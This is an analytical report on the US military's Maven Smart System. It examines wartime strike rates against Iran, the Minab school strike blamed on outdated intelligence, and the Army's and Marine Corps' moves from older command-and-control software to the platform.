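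If so, the estimate does not match the pace of strikes in the war very well. The official was estimating capacity with computer vision alone, rather than reporting a count of strikes. Adding the official's fivefold gain from language models would bring that capacity to 5,000 a day. MSS included a language model during the war, yet US forces struck about a fifth of that number on the first day and about a fifteenth on an average day. Either the estimate was too high or something other than the software limited the number of strikes.

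Having more aircraft and munitions is an obvious possible reason for the increase in the first day's total. Every target needs at least one weapon and something to launch it, and faster software doesn't supply these. A country that chooses when to start a war can assemble ships, aircraft and missiles beforehand and use many of them at once. After that, crews need rest and ships need reloading. CSIS doesn't say how many aircraft or weapons were used on the first day, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from having more of them.

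The old target list is another possible explanation for the early pace of strikes. In the weeks before the attack, planners added hundreds of locations to the sites that Central Command had collected over decades, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post. With such a list, US forces could have struck 1,000 targets on the first day even if MSS had not found any new ones. The later drop in the daily rate fits this explanation, since staff would have had to rely more on targets found during the fighting, but a shortage of aircraft or weapons could also explain it.

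MSS may still have sped up work on the prepared list. Bloomberg's investigation, summarized in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), found that preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts and now took minutes. How much this matters depends on whether the hours were for each target or for a whole list. Preparing 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift would take 250 people at two hours per target, but about ten people at five minutes per target. If the hours were for the whole list, MSS saved one team part of a day.

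A better baseline would be the opening day of an earlier American air campaign that also began with a prepared target list, such as those against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, adjusted for the number of aircraft and missiles. MSS very likely let fewer people prepare more strikes, but the figure of ten does not measure its effect.

### The last doubling of users

James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, announced that the number of MSS users had doubled between January and September 2026. He connected the rise with the war: "Then [Operation] Epic Fury kicks off, and now we're up to over 100,000."

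The rate of user growth does not suggest that the war drove it, although the timing fits. The number of users rose from about 20,000 to 50,000 in the eight months before January, a factor of 2.5, and roughly doubled in the eight months after. Palantir told CSIS that the user base had doubled every six months for more than two years. At that pace, it would have grown from 50,000 in January to about 126,000 by September without any war. The published figures are too round to establish that growth slowed, but they show no acceleration.

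The war may have kept the pace from slowing, but other causes were also at work. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a program of record, an approved program with its own place in the budget, and Mazol said the Pentagon was spreading it to all the commands and to the National Guard Bureau. According to DefenseScoop, a Guard officer was already in an MSS class in Virginia on 20 February, eight days before the first strikes.

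### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 a.m. local time on the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. AP (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school. Iranian state media gave a higher toll, which some outlets report as 168 people and others as 168 children and 14 adults.

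The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Air Force Times, satellite images analyzed by Amnesty International show that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had a website and was active on social media.

O'Connor writes that the Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not published its findings by 26 November. An independent investigation reached Central Command in April. An official quoted in CNN's July report, carried by KEYT, attributed the delay to failures that went back years and had several layers. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress called for the findings that same month. In October, Bloomberg's sources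 said that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed people who talked to reporters.

Their accounts largely agree that the error began with outdated information. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported for CNN in March, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, that Central Command had used such information to create the target coordinates. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labeled the school as an IRGC facility. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted by the Oman Observer, describes a check that should have caught the error: intelligence officers are expected to verify old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency with newer imagery or data from NGA. The report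 adds that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may be why the record was out of date.

Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated calls to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). According to Albergotti, human reviewers should have looked at the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If something seemed odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision check comparing old and new satellite images, which could have revealed the new walls and a separate entrance. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone requested this check.

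The military's civilian harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth scaled it back dramatically soon after taking office in 2025, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2026). Nothing on the target board in Stanley's March demonstration replaced the specialists' assessment.

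### What MSS contributed to the error

Early accounts mostly attributed the error to people rather than the software. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the error was probably a common human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the analysts who had built the target list. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make such an error, since even an internet search could have found the school.

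People involved in the internal review later told Bloomberg that MSS had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. These sources were closer to the investigation than most of those quoted in March, but they remain anonymous, and no published official finding confirms their account.

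The two accounts are compatible. On this reading, the error began with an outdated label that people had left in a database. MSS passed it on, and other people trusted the resulting list without checking it. The shared map can make outdated records harder to notice, because an analyst who no longer opens the original database may not see how old an entry is.

Without MSS, the same record could well have led to the same strike. The base was a prepared target, and targeting errors of this size long predate AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, an error investigators blamed on overwhelmed personnel. MSS could still have made the mistake more likely by helping planners put more targets on the first day's list than reviewers could examine properly. The Washington Post reported years-old intelligence and hundreds of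 late additions, which suggests that reviewers had a heavy load. But no public evidence shows how long anyone spent on the school's entry, or whether they would have spent more time on it if the list had been shorter.

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to MSS, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays another Bloomberg report. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more publicly available information, the kind that would have shown the school's website, and tightened its procedures for refreshing old targets. These checks were probably not routine in February, since they were added after the strike.

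MSS still can't correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases on its own. It is connected to these older systems but hasn't replaced them for targeting records, so a wrong entry stays wrong until somebody corrects it at the source. Some defense officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence will cause another such strike. Central Command now relies on MSS, and therefore on Palantir's engineers, for both the list and part of the checking.

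### The dispute over responsibility

The UN mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a second strike. Its experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They ruled out a stray missile and spillover damage from the attack on the base. This finding is consistent with the reports of outdated data, because a crew could have hit the building it aimed at while being wrong about what the building was.

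In their responses, US officials have mostly addressed the charge that they meant to kill civilians. "We never target civilians," Hegseth said in March, in an interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes. The White House dismissed the UN council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, went somewhat further, testifying that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The government has not formally accepted responsibility.

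Human Rights Watch made a different complaint in *Iran* (2026), arguing that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A denial of intent does not answer this complaint. An honest mistake can still be a violation, because the laws of war require an attacker to do what is feasible to verify a target. According to a description quoted in The Intercept (2026), staff usually corroborate a target with other intelligence, then examine it and any civilians nearby as close to the time of the strike as possible. According to press accounts of Minab, the military could have taken these steps but did not.

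On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including MSS, to identify the school as a target. Representative Jason Crow wrote again in October to ask for a publication date. The Pentagon could answer the Democrats' question from the data tags in MSS, but this would improve accountability only if it released what it found.

The second strike in the UN report hit Lamerd, also on 28 February. The mission said that missiles had scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area, killing 22 civilians. It identified them as Precision Strike Missiles, an American weapon, and described the sports complex as "clearly identifiable". Central Command denies that it carried out the strike. AP's account of the findings does not mention MSS or faulty data, and the cause is not established while the two sides disagree about who fired. Lamerd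 therefore cannot be counted as a failure of MSS, or as a case in which people misused software that worked properly.

### Whether AI ran the war

A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war, and regretted that the administration was not explaining to the public how the military uses AI responsibly. The Pentagon declined to answer the site's questions about MSS, citing operational security. Officials have since said that the software does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. His view was not a finding of the investigation.

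The public evidence supports these officials' narrow claim that MSS doesn't "select" targets. Bloomberg's sources described it as informing a human decision, and did not say that it had ordered or carried out the attack. But a platform can have a large influence without selecting targets, because the sites it recommends for the first day of a war shape what commanders consider, even if they can reject every one. At Minab, people who had the authority to refuse a recommendation reportedly trusted it too much.

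Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review." Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target, so mistakes will follow. It is uncertain how far this applies to the targets prepared for the first day. One thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers had at least a day or two, and sometimes years, to look at a fixed site beforehand. Short review times are a more serious worry for targets that staff found during the fighting.

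Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, thinks the debate over whether a person or a machine decides misses the larger risk. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. He told O'Connor that the important thing was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards," and that militaries rarely get AI tools with features for protecting civilians because they rarely ask for them. The changes made to MSS after the deaths at Minab support his view that such features are possible.

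### Targets struck and what they achieved

Stanley called the 13,000 targets "data-centric warfare" and spoke of "magic on the battlefield." The number measures output. A missile depot and an empty shed would each count as one target, and the total would not fall if Iran repaired what US forces had hit.

By late November, almost nine months after the first strikes, the United States had not achieved the decisive result that the administration had repeatedly declared. O'Connor reports that Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking US forces in the region, and that the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, was effectively blockaded. In July, Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of designated targets was "mostly exhausted," according to sources cited by Axios.

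Exhausting the target list would mean that US forces had succeeded in striking most of what they set out to strike. Since Iran went on fighting, the list either lacked the targets that mattered most or was based too much on the idea that bombing could force an outcome. O'Connor notes that commanders also ran short of targets in the Korean War and in Afghanistan, so the problem is older than MSS. The software may bring a military to that point sooner. Feldstein thinks that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory."

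A fair test of MSS would use the damage assessments it stores after each strike. The Pentagon could use them to work out how many of the 13,000 targets its forces destroyed, how many they missed or had to strike again, and how many turned out to be something other than what the map had shown. Judging MSS by the outcome of the war would be unfair, because people set the war's aims and, according to former officials who spoke to O'Connor, the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do.

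## The Army's command posts

A command post is the tent, vehicle or building from which a commander and staff run an Army unit. For several years, the standard software in command posts has been the Command Post Computing Environment (CPCE). The Army's move away from CPCE is the clearest public case of MSS replacing a named system. CPCE provides a shared map of friendly and enemy positions, messaging, and web-based tools for working on plans together. The Army issued it to headquarters from the battalion, which has several hundred soldiers, up to the corps, which has tens of thousands.

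CPCE runs on servers that units take with them. DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment (CPCE)* describes a full server stack for brigades and larger headquarters and a laptop-based version for battalions. The main contractors are an Army software center in New Jersey and the Danish company Systematic. The Army wanted CPCE to become the collection point for data from sensors, aviation, logistics, artillery and intelligence. Officials now have much the same ambition for MSS.

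### The consolidation before this one

CPCE was meant to reduce the clutter of separate systems in command posts. The U.S. Army's *Army streamlines warfighting functions inside command post* describes posts filled with a dozen or more screens, where each stand-alone system showed only a segment of the data. Breaking Defense reported that a single brigade command post might have five types of laptop and four types of server stack. Units were also using a dozen versions of Command Post of the Future, an older program.

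Before the Army could put a common system on top of this mixture, it had to standardize what units already had. The U.S. Army's *Army improving simplicity, strengthening capabilities with mission command network updates* set out a plan to do this in more than 400 units over 28 months, starting in August 2017. Pomerleau (2019) reported that the Army finished in 25 months, removing 86 old versions of software and hardware from over 425 units.

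Some of the 86 items were versions of the same program. Cutting Command Post of the Future from twelve versions to one would remove eleven items from the list, but every unit would still use the program. The Army also planned to keep its version of the Global Command and Control System but run it on shared machines, which would eliminate about 100 servers and 1,000 laptops. Both changes would save on equipment and maintenance, but the size of the reduction depends on whether one counts programs, versions or machines. Stanley's "six, eight, ten" systems is also ambiguous, because he has not said whether two versions of one program count once or twice.

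After a trial in November 2018, DOT&E found that the first version of CPCE did not do its job, was not reliable or usable enough, and could not withstand cyberattack. The Army approved it for units anyway in July 2019. An improved version did better at Fort Carson, Colorado, in June 2021, where it gave staff a single shared picture. But it was still unreliable, and the Army had trained soldiers badly. Staff working on current operations could not share plans with those working on future ones, and when CPCE failed, they went back to paper maps.

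The Army continued the program. *Army's mission command convergence efforts laying foundation for tactical data fabric* (Eimers, 2022) described the next version as a step toward a "single pane of glass" that would absorb the artillery and intelligence applications. In October 2023, the Army restructured the program and limited the planned operational test to cybersecurity, according to DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)*. DOT&E found that trained defenders could protect this version from attack, but it could not judge whether the software had become more useful or reliable.

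The well-documented faults of the Army's existing system help explain its interest in replacing it with MSS. But the Army has promised its staffs one screen for everything before, and the obstacles then were mostly reliability and training, which a better map does not fix.

### Twelve soldiers in Puerto Rico

In June 2026, the 166th Regional Support Group, an Army Reserve headquarters, was preparing to deploy and take over from another support group that already had working products in MSS. The 166th's commander, Colonel Laura Miller, told a visiting team from the Mission Command Center of Excellence, then the Army's lead organization for command and control, that her unit had no immediate access to the software.

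The team trained twelve soldiers in the first week of June, DVIDS reported. The basic operator course covered mapping and layering data in Gaia, the map application in MSS. A second course taught soldiers to turn raw data into small applications with little or no programming. The team and the unit also designed a dashboard with simulated data for upcoming drills. Then they copied the outgoing group's MSS products for the 166th, which the team said put the unit months ahead of schedule.

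A training exercise, which DVIDS does not name, followed from 7 to 14 June. The DVIDS account went online on 10 June, so it could not include the outcome. The unit had twelve trained people, a copied dashboard, and an information systems officer in charge of both. The account does not describe any trial in which staff did the same task first on CPCE and then on MSS.

Micheal Clowser's account claims that MSS cuts the time for tactical decisions "from hours to seconds" but offers no measurement. Clowser also leads the center's training plan for MSS. He praises the platform's ability to detect and track targets, but a support group has little obvious use for that. The 166th mainly needed a current map and a way to show other headquarters what it had and what condition it was in.

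The saving in hardware is more convincing. CPCE needs server stacks and specialized equipment, while a unit using MSS needs only user licenses and so has less to transport and set up. But a command post without its own servers depends on a connection to wherever MSS is running, whereas CPCE can keep at least its local data available when the link fails. That difference would matter a great deal to a brigade whose enemy was jamming its radios, though it may hardly matter at a base with good communications.

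The 166th switched to MSS because the unit it was replacing used it. Each headquarters that switches therefore gives the next one a reason to do the same, whether or not anyone has shown that the new system is better.

### What it costs to retrain

In March 2026, the Army had just spent a week training instructors for a planned standardized, eight-hour, hands-on course for MSS operators, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training and education* (Stenson, 2026). By June, the Army had cut the operator course to six hours and added a two-hour overview for senior leaders and a 40-hour course for builders, the soldiers who make dashboards and applications for their units. A ten-day advanced course was in development. The training material also included 70 tutorial videos and a chatbot that answers questions about procedures.

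The course on building things with the map takes 40 hours, compared with 6 for the operator course, which teaches soldiers to use it. If all twelve soldiers in Puerto Rico took both courses, they spent 12 × (6 + 40) = 552 hours in training, enough time to put 92 people through the operator course. That excludes the instructors' time and any time the unit later spends on its own applications.

A six-hour operator course could also leave MSS users struggling with advanced features. Soldiers told DOT&E's testers that CPCE's basic features were easy to use but that advanced ones, such as sharing operations orders, were hard. If MSS users have the same problem, most of a headquarters could depend on a few trained builders. In the 166th, those builders are reservists, who will eventually leave or move to other jobs.

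The Army is also adding MSS to its officers' education. Leaders at the Command and General Staff College planned to include it in the core curriculum for majors and other field-grade officers, so that graduates would know the systems their units use. An Army official quoted by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, said the college was receiving some of the software so that captains and majors could get used to it.

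The training makes the change harder to reverse, because officers who have learned only MSS can't easily switch to CPCE. If the Army chose another supplier, applications built in Palantir's tools would probably need rebuilding, and the 166th's copied dashboard would lose its value. Of all the training, the builder courses give units the most control over their own software, but they also add the most to the Army's dependence on Palantir.

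Three weeks after the Puerto Rico visit, the Army was due to close the training center that had run it and move the center's people and duties to a new directorate, according to *Combined Arms Command to inactivate Mission Command Center of Excellence* (Stenson, 2026).

### The Army's other replacement

Besides MSS, the Army is buying another successor to CPCE called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a set of hardware and software for its fighting units. *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), divides NGC2 into four layers. The transport layer consists of the radios and satellite links that carry data, and the infrastructure layer consists of servers and cloud computing. The data layer gives every program a common source of information. The application layer contains the tools that soldiers see and use.

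Only NGC2's data and application layers do work comparable to that of MSS. They made up about 11 percent of the Army's $3.308 billion request for NGC2 in fiscal 2026, with $140 million for data and $215 million for applications. The rest was for infrastructure and transport, which MSS does not provide. The Washington Times (2026) put the following year's request at about $4 billion and called NGC2 the Army's biggest modernization project.

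III Armored Corps, at Fort Hood in Texas, began receiving NGC2 equipment in September. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the corps is getting only the transport and infrastructure layers for now. These layers replace the Warfighter Information Network-Tactical, a communications network that the Army began issuing in 2004, but not CPCE, which runs on top of such a network. I Corps, in Washington state, is the next unit due to receive all four layers, with software deliveries planned from October.

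Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, led one of the competing prototypes with the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin led the other with the 25th. In June the U.S. Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for both divisions. The layer combines Anduril's Lattice software with Palantir's Foundry and a data platform from a third company, Raft. In October Anduril won a contract to extend the data layer to I Corps, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years with an initial commitment of $162.8 million, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*. A week later, Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* that nine companies are sharing a further $93.6 million to build applications.

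Foundry is part of both NGC2 and MSS and is the only documented link between them. Sharing it should make it easier to pass data between the two systems but does not guarantee it, because two organizations can set up Foundry with different definitions of a unit or a vehicle, which somebody then has to match. The Army's announcements about NGC2 in June and July do not mention MSS, and the Army does not appear to have explained publicly how the two exchange data.

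NGC2 and MSS overlap. Both are meant to give staff a shared picture of the battlefield, and the U.S. Army says NGC2 replaces older command systems at every level from the individual soldier to the corps, which includes every headquarters CPCE was built for. According to GAO, NGC2's picture is still in development, and the Army is using another commercial product, which GAO does not name, until NGC2 arrives. If that product is MSS, then some of the Army regards MSS as temporary while the training schools are treating it as permanent.

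The Army could sensibly give NGC2 to units that fight on the move with unreliable communications, and MSS to larger headquarters and the units that connect to them, like the 166th. It may intend something like this, but it has not published such a rule. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control purchases, told reporters after a July test that redundant applications might not go to further units (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Army could choose which map to keep when it decides which applications to drop.

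Anduril argues that "No single company should control every element" of the Army's command-and-control software. More than 60 companies contribute to NGC2, which spreads the work around, but NGC2 is not an independent fallback for MSS because a falling-out with Palantir would affect NGC2's data layer and nearly all of MSS.

NGC2 is also far from ready for use across the Army. During the July test in the Mojave Desert, soldiers cooled overheating equipment with T-shirts soaked in ice water. The 4th Infantry Division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "functional but not optimized". The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found that the Army had no schedule for which units would get NGC2 each year and no estimate of the lifetime cost. The Army estimates that equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone cost over $1 billion.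 Many headquarters will need CPCE, MSS or both until the 2030s.

### Who has moved and what still runs

The training in Puerto Rico shows the Army moving staff from CPCE to MSS, and Stenson describes MSS as designed to automate tasks that staff used to do in CPCE. It is unclear how far the move has gone. The account of the training covers twelve people and has no information on whether the 166th stopped using CPCE afterwards.

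There is no comparable sign that CPCE is being retired. The accounts of the MSS training do not give a date for switching it off or mention the 166th giving up its servers. By contrast, soldiers at Fort Hood are to turn in their old network equipment when they collect the new set under NGC2.

Michael Obadal, the Army's undersecretary, said in March that the fiscal 2027 budget would merge funding lines for command and control, according to Breaking Defense's *Army C2 to see more budget line consolidation in FY27* (2026). A merged line lets the Army move money quickly from an old program to a new one. But if CPCE's funding becomes part of a larger total, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the Army has stopped paying for it. If the Army does shut CPCE down, the managers of MSS and NGC2 could each list it as a system they replaced, counting one retirement twice.

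## The Marine Corps: accounts across the service

The Army is moving its headquarters to MSS a few at a time. The Marine Corps instead bought access for most of the service at once, and less than a year later it ordered every unit to use the platform for one routine job.

### From an urgent request to a service-wide license

In 2024, I Marine Expeditionary Force, one of the Corps' three large combat formations, asked for an AI-enabled command-and-control platform through an urgent needs statement, which units use to request things they say they can't wait for. According to the Corps' September 2025 licensing message, it approved the request that March and chose MSS because several combatant commands already used it. A Marine headquarters that may have to lead forces from several services has good reason to share a map with the command above it.

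The U.S. Marine Corps finalized the contract for unlimited access to MSS on 15 August 2025, while all three of its expeditionary forces were still trying out the system with a limited number of users. That evaluation was due to end by 30 September. The Corps said the trials had provided valuable feedback, but it doesn't appear to have published the results.

The press release for the first license promised access for "all Marines", but the licensing message offered accounts only to people in listed commands, and only on SIPRNet, the military's secret-level network. The long list included headquarters staff, infantry divisions and bases, but not the Marine Forces Reserve. New users had to register with NGA and then request an account, and a person reviewed each request.

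A broader license took effect on 1 October 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that anyone assigned or attached to a covered command, at any level, can now have an account on each network they are authorized to use. An unnamed source told Vincent that this covers the unclassified, secret and top secret versions of MSS. The Reserve is now included. The headquarters that lead Marines under each combatant command still get their accounts through that command.

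Every command must name someone to lead its use of MSS and find out who holds the same job in the units above and below it. The Corps also asks commands led by generals to report that person's name to Project Dynamis, its team for AI-powered command and control, and to Task Force Maven. An updated implementation plan is still to come. The Corps did not immediately answer Vincent's question about the price.

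Far fewer Marines use MSS than are allowed to have an account. About 5,500 used it in the month before a late-August summit on the platform, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). That is about 3 percent of the roughly 170,000 people on active duty in the Corps. Most Marines don't work on a staff, so a low share is not in itself a failure. But the Corps made MSS compulsory for situation reports on 7 July, probably before most of that month, so even this compulsory use seems to have involved only a few people in each unit.

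### How a unit files a situation report

In a situation report, or SITREP, a unit tells its superiors what it is doing and what condition it is in. Until July 2026 this was a written document. Each headquarters wrote its own and merged in the reports from the units below it, and the next headquarters up then did the same. If a battalion's report passed through a regiment, a division and an expeditionary force, and each took two hours to merge the reports it received, the battalion's news would be six hours old when the last of them finished. Each headquarters could also lose details when it rewrote the reports.

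The Corps has replaced this procedure with the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), an application inside MSS. According to a U.S. Marine Corps (2026) press release, staff enter information in set fields instead of paragraphs, and ODIN fills in some fields from the Corps' official databases. The software then combines figures on personnel, equipment and supplies from many units and displays them on a dashboard. A general can look up a battalion without waiting for three headquarters to pass its report along, and neighboring units can share data.

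The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) made ODIN the official, mandatory tool for SITREPs from 7 July and told commanders to activate their MSS licenses so that they could comply. A separate task order was to give units their instructions and the link to the application, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates use of new digital app for SITREPs* (2026).

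The order applied to the whole Corps, including the Reserve, but the license didn't cover the Reserve until 1 October, 12 weeks later. Reservists mobilized to support a unit with MSS could get access through that unit. It is unclear how the others were supposed to file in the meantime.

Lieutenant General Jay Bargeron, who authorized the change, said that ODIN "returns valuable time to our commanders". It likely does, given how much copying the old method involved, but the Corps has offered no figures. It could easily get them by asking a few headquarters how many hours they spent on SITREPs in June and in September.

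Set fields can also leave out important details. A battalion with 36 of its 40 trucks running would show 90 percent on the dashboard, which sounds healthy, even if the four broken trucks were the only ones that carried fuel and the battalion couldn't go far. An officer writing a paragraph would have mentioned the fuel trucks first. ODIN may well have a box for comments, but somebody has to fill it in and somebody further up has to read it, which brings back part of the old work.

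The databases matter even more, because an outdated maintenance record could reach a commander's dashboard much as an outdated record at Minab reportedly passed into MSS and onto a target list. Harper (2026) reported in *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship* that the Corps designated officers in December to manage each area of its data and to appoint "data stewards" under them. That should make it easier to find the person responsible for a wrong entry, though it came five months after units had to start relying on the entries.

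### What ODIN replaced

ODIN replaced a way of writing documents, and the Corps has not named any software that ODIN made unnecessary, so it would add nothing to Stanley's count of "six, eight, ten" systems. ODIN is still strong evidence of migration, because staff must now do a recurring part of their work in MSS.

The change is also smaller than some accounts suggest. The press release's "definitive end to manual, document-centric reporting" is true of SITREPs at most. The Corps' order sends after-action reviews elsewhere, although Military Times' *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026) reported that the platform would replace the manual process for those as well. Active units submit these reviews to the training command within 30 days of an event, and reserve units within 60. Top secret lessons go into a separate joint system. A unit must still send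 its official history to the Corps' historians as a single PDF with a signed cover page.

Still, ODIN is a good example of a platform taking over office work its designers never had in mind. The Corps adopted MSS for battle management, and a reporting application then made the license necessary for units that may never nominate a target. Other applications could follow, because the Corps has made shared platforms the easy choice. In July the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* listed six, including MSS, that units can use instead of buying their own tools. Semper Admin Portal's *Enterprise AI, Data, and Software Platforms*, a guide to the policy, says Marines should check these six before they buy or build anything else.

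The guide adds that a tool built within a platform's existing security approval needs no further cybersecurity action. An office that wants to track its ammunition can therefore buy a separate program and seek approval for it, or build one on a shared platform and skip that step. Most offices will surely prefer to build. If they build on MSS, each new tool gives more people a reason to log in and, as in the Army, deepens the Marine Corps' dependence on Palantir.

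The list also includes alternatives to MSS. The War Data Platform analyzes large amounts of data, GenAI.mil provides generative AI, and the Tactical Assault Kit, or TAK, maps what is happening around a unit. An office could also build its ammunition tracker on the Corps' low-code platform without using MSS. The Corps is reducing the number of separate tools, but it has not settled on one platform.

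### The systems still in the portfolio

Colonel Jeffery Van Bourgondien, who manages the Marine Corps' command-and-control programs, presented his portfolio in April 2026. His slides, *Modern Day Marine Brief* (Van Bourgondien, 2026), divide the software for commanding and for fighting between two teams, with 11 entries in all. MSS appears in one entry, "TWB - MSS". TWB is presumably Target Workbench, the targeting tool in MSS. The office that buys the Corps' command software thus treated MSS as one product among many, and mainly as a targeting product.

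The slides name no system to be retired and give no shutdown dates, but they do show which systems MSS could plausibly replace. The best candidates are those whose main product is a shared map, such as the Global Command and Control System and JTCW. JTCW lets Marines open such a map in a web browser, according to Marine Corps Systems Command. Both systems were still on the list in April. A version of JTCW planned for 2017 received its updates over the Global Command and Control System's network. If JTCW still gets its updates that way, the Corps can't simply switch off the older system and keep JTCW.

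Other entries do jobs that MSS cannot. The U.S. Marine Corps describes NOTM, for instance, as a satellite communication system that keeps Marines connected while they move. MSS needs equipment like this to reach users in the field, so wider use of MSS makes NOTM more valuable.

The stated policy is to connect MSS to everything in between, such as the software for artillery and air operations. The 2025 licensing message told the Project Dynamis team to deliver a version of MSS that "integrates with" the Corps' other command systems. It didn't name those systems or say whether any would later be retired.

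| Outcome | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Retired | No named system and no shutdown date |
| Kept | The systems in the April 2026 portfolio, including two shared maps that overlap with MSS |
| Connected to MSS | A general instruction from 2025, without a list of systems |

The Marine Corps may retire some systems. Van Bourgondien's office wanted fewer separate systems and was studying what software, licenses and hardware its programs could share. But it was also planning its own common data layer and user interface, under the principle that the Corps "will own its Architecture, Infrastructure, and Data". MSS is also roughly a data layer with a shared interface. The Corps has also sent a separate command-and-control prototype to the 12th Marine Littoral Regiment, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Announces Project Dynamis to Accelerate AI-Powered Decision Advantage*.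 Like the Army, the Corps is paying for MSS while developing something that overlaps with it.

The duplication does give the Corps a fallback for the shared map. The only fallback for ODIN in the public orders is going back to written reports.

### Units with little or no connection

MSS runs in the cloud, so Marines need a connection to use it. The Corps wants to operate as a "stand-in force," with small units spread out within reach of an enemy's weapons. These units may have only a weak radio or satellite link.

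How much this matters depends on what the unit needs to send. Over a slow radio link that carries 2,400 bits per second, a 2-kilobyte report (16,000 bits) takes about 7 seconds to send, while a 5-megabyte satellite image (40 million bits) takes more than four and a half hours. The set fields of a SITREP are therefore well suited to a poor link, but the imagery and video that made MSS famous are not. In its announcements, the Corps doesn't say whether a Marine can fill in ODIN offline and send the result later.

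When there is no link, a unit needs to have the software and data with it. At a workshop covered by Vincent (2026) in April, a speaker for the Corps said that local AI can keep decisions going when the connection fails, but that the computers have to be carried, powered and cooled, and give off heat that an enemy can detect. They also tend to run smaller and less capable models. A small unit cut off from the cloud would have a weaker version of MSS at best.

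Project Dynamis worked on this in exercises at five sites from 3 to 20 March 2026. At Fort Carson, Marines used MSS for their shared picture alongside the Army's 4th Infantry Division, and the team tested ways for lower-level units to use MSS data over poor connections. A mesh network, which can reroute data when one link fails, connected the participants. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026) reported that the Marines cut the time for airspace deconfliction (keeping aircraft out of a rocket's path) by up to 80 percent.

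That gain came from sending the rockets' flight paths digitally to Marine, Navy and Army systems, which required a working network, so the number does not measure performance over weak connections. "Up to" describes the best case, and the Corps did not publish the starting time. The long-range strikes were simulated. The account has no figures on how well MSS data held up over a degraded link, although one planner said the work in Charleston had taught the team how to organize data when a unit needs its own servers.

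The Corps plans to buy such servers. Van Bourgondien's briefing calls for faster purchases of the Operational Command Post, the Corps' computing equipment for units in the field, and shows approved applications running on it locally. The briefing does not establish whether MSS will be one of them. If it isn't, Marines who lose their connection will have to switch to different software.

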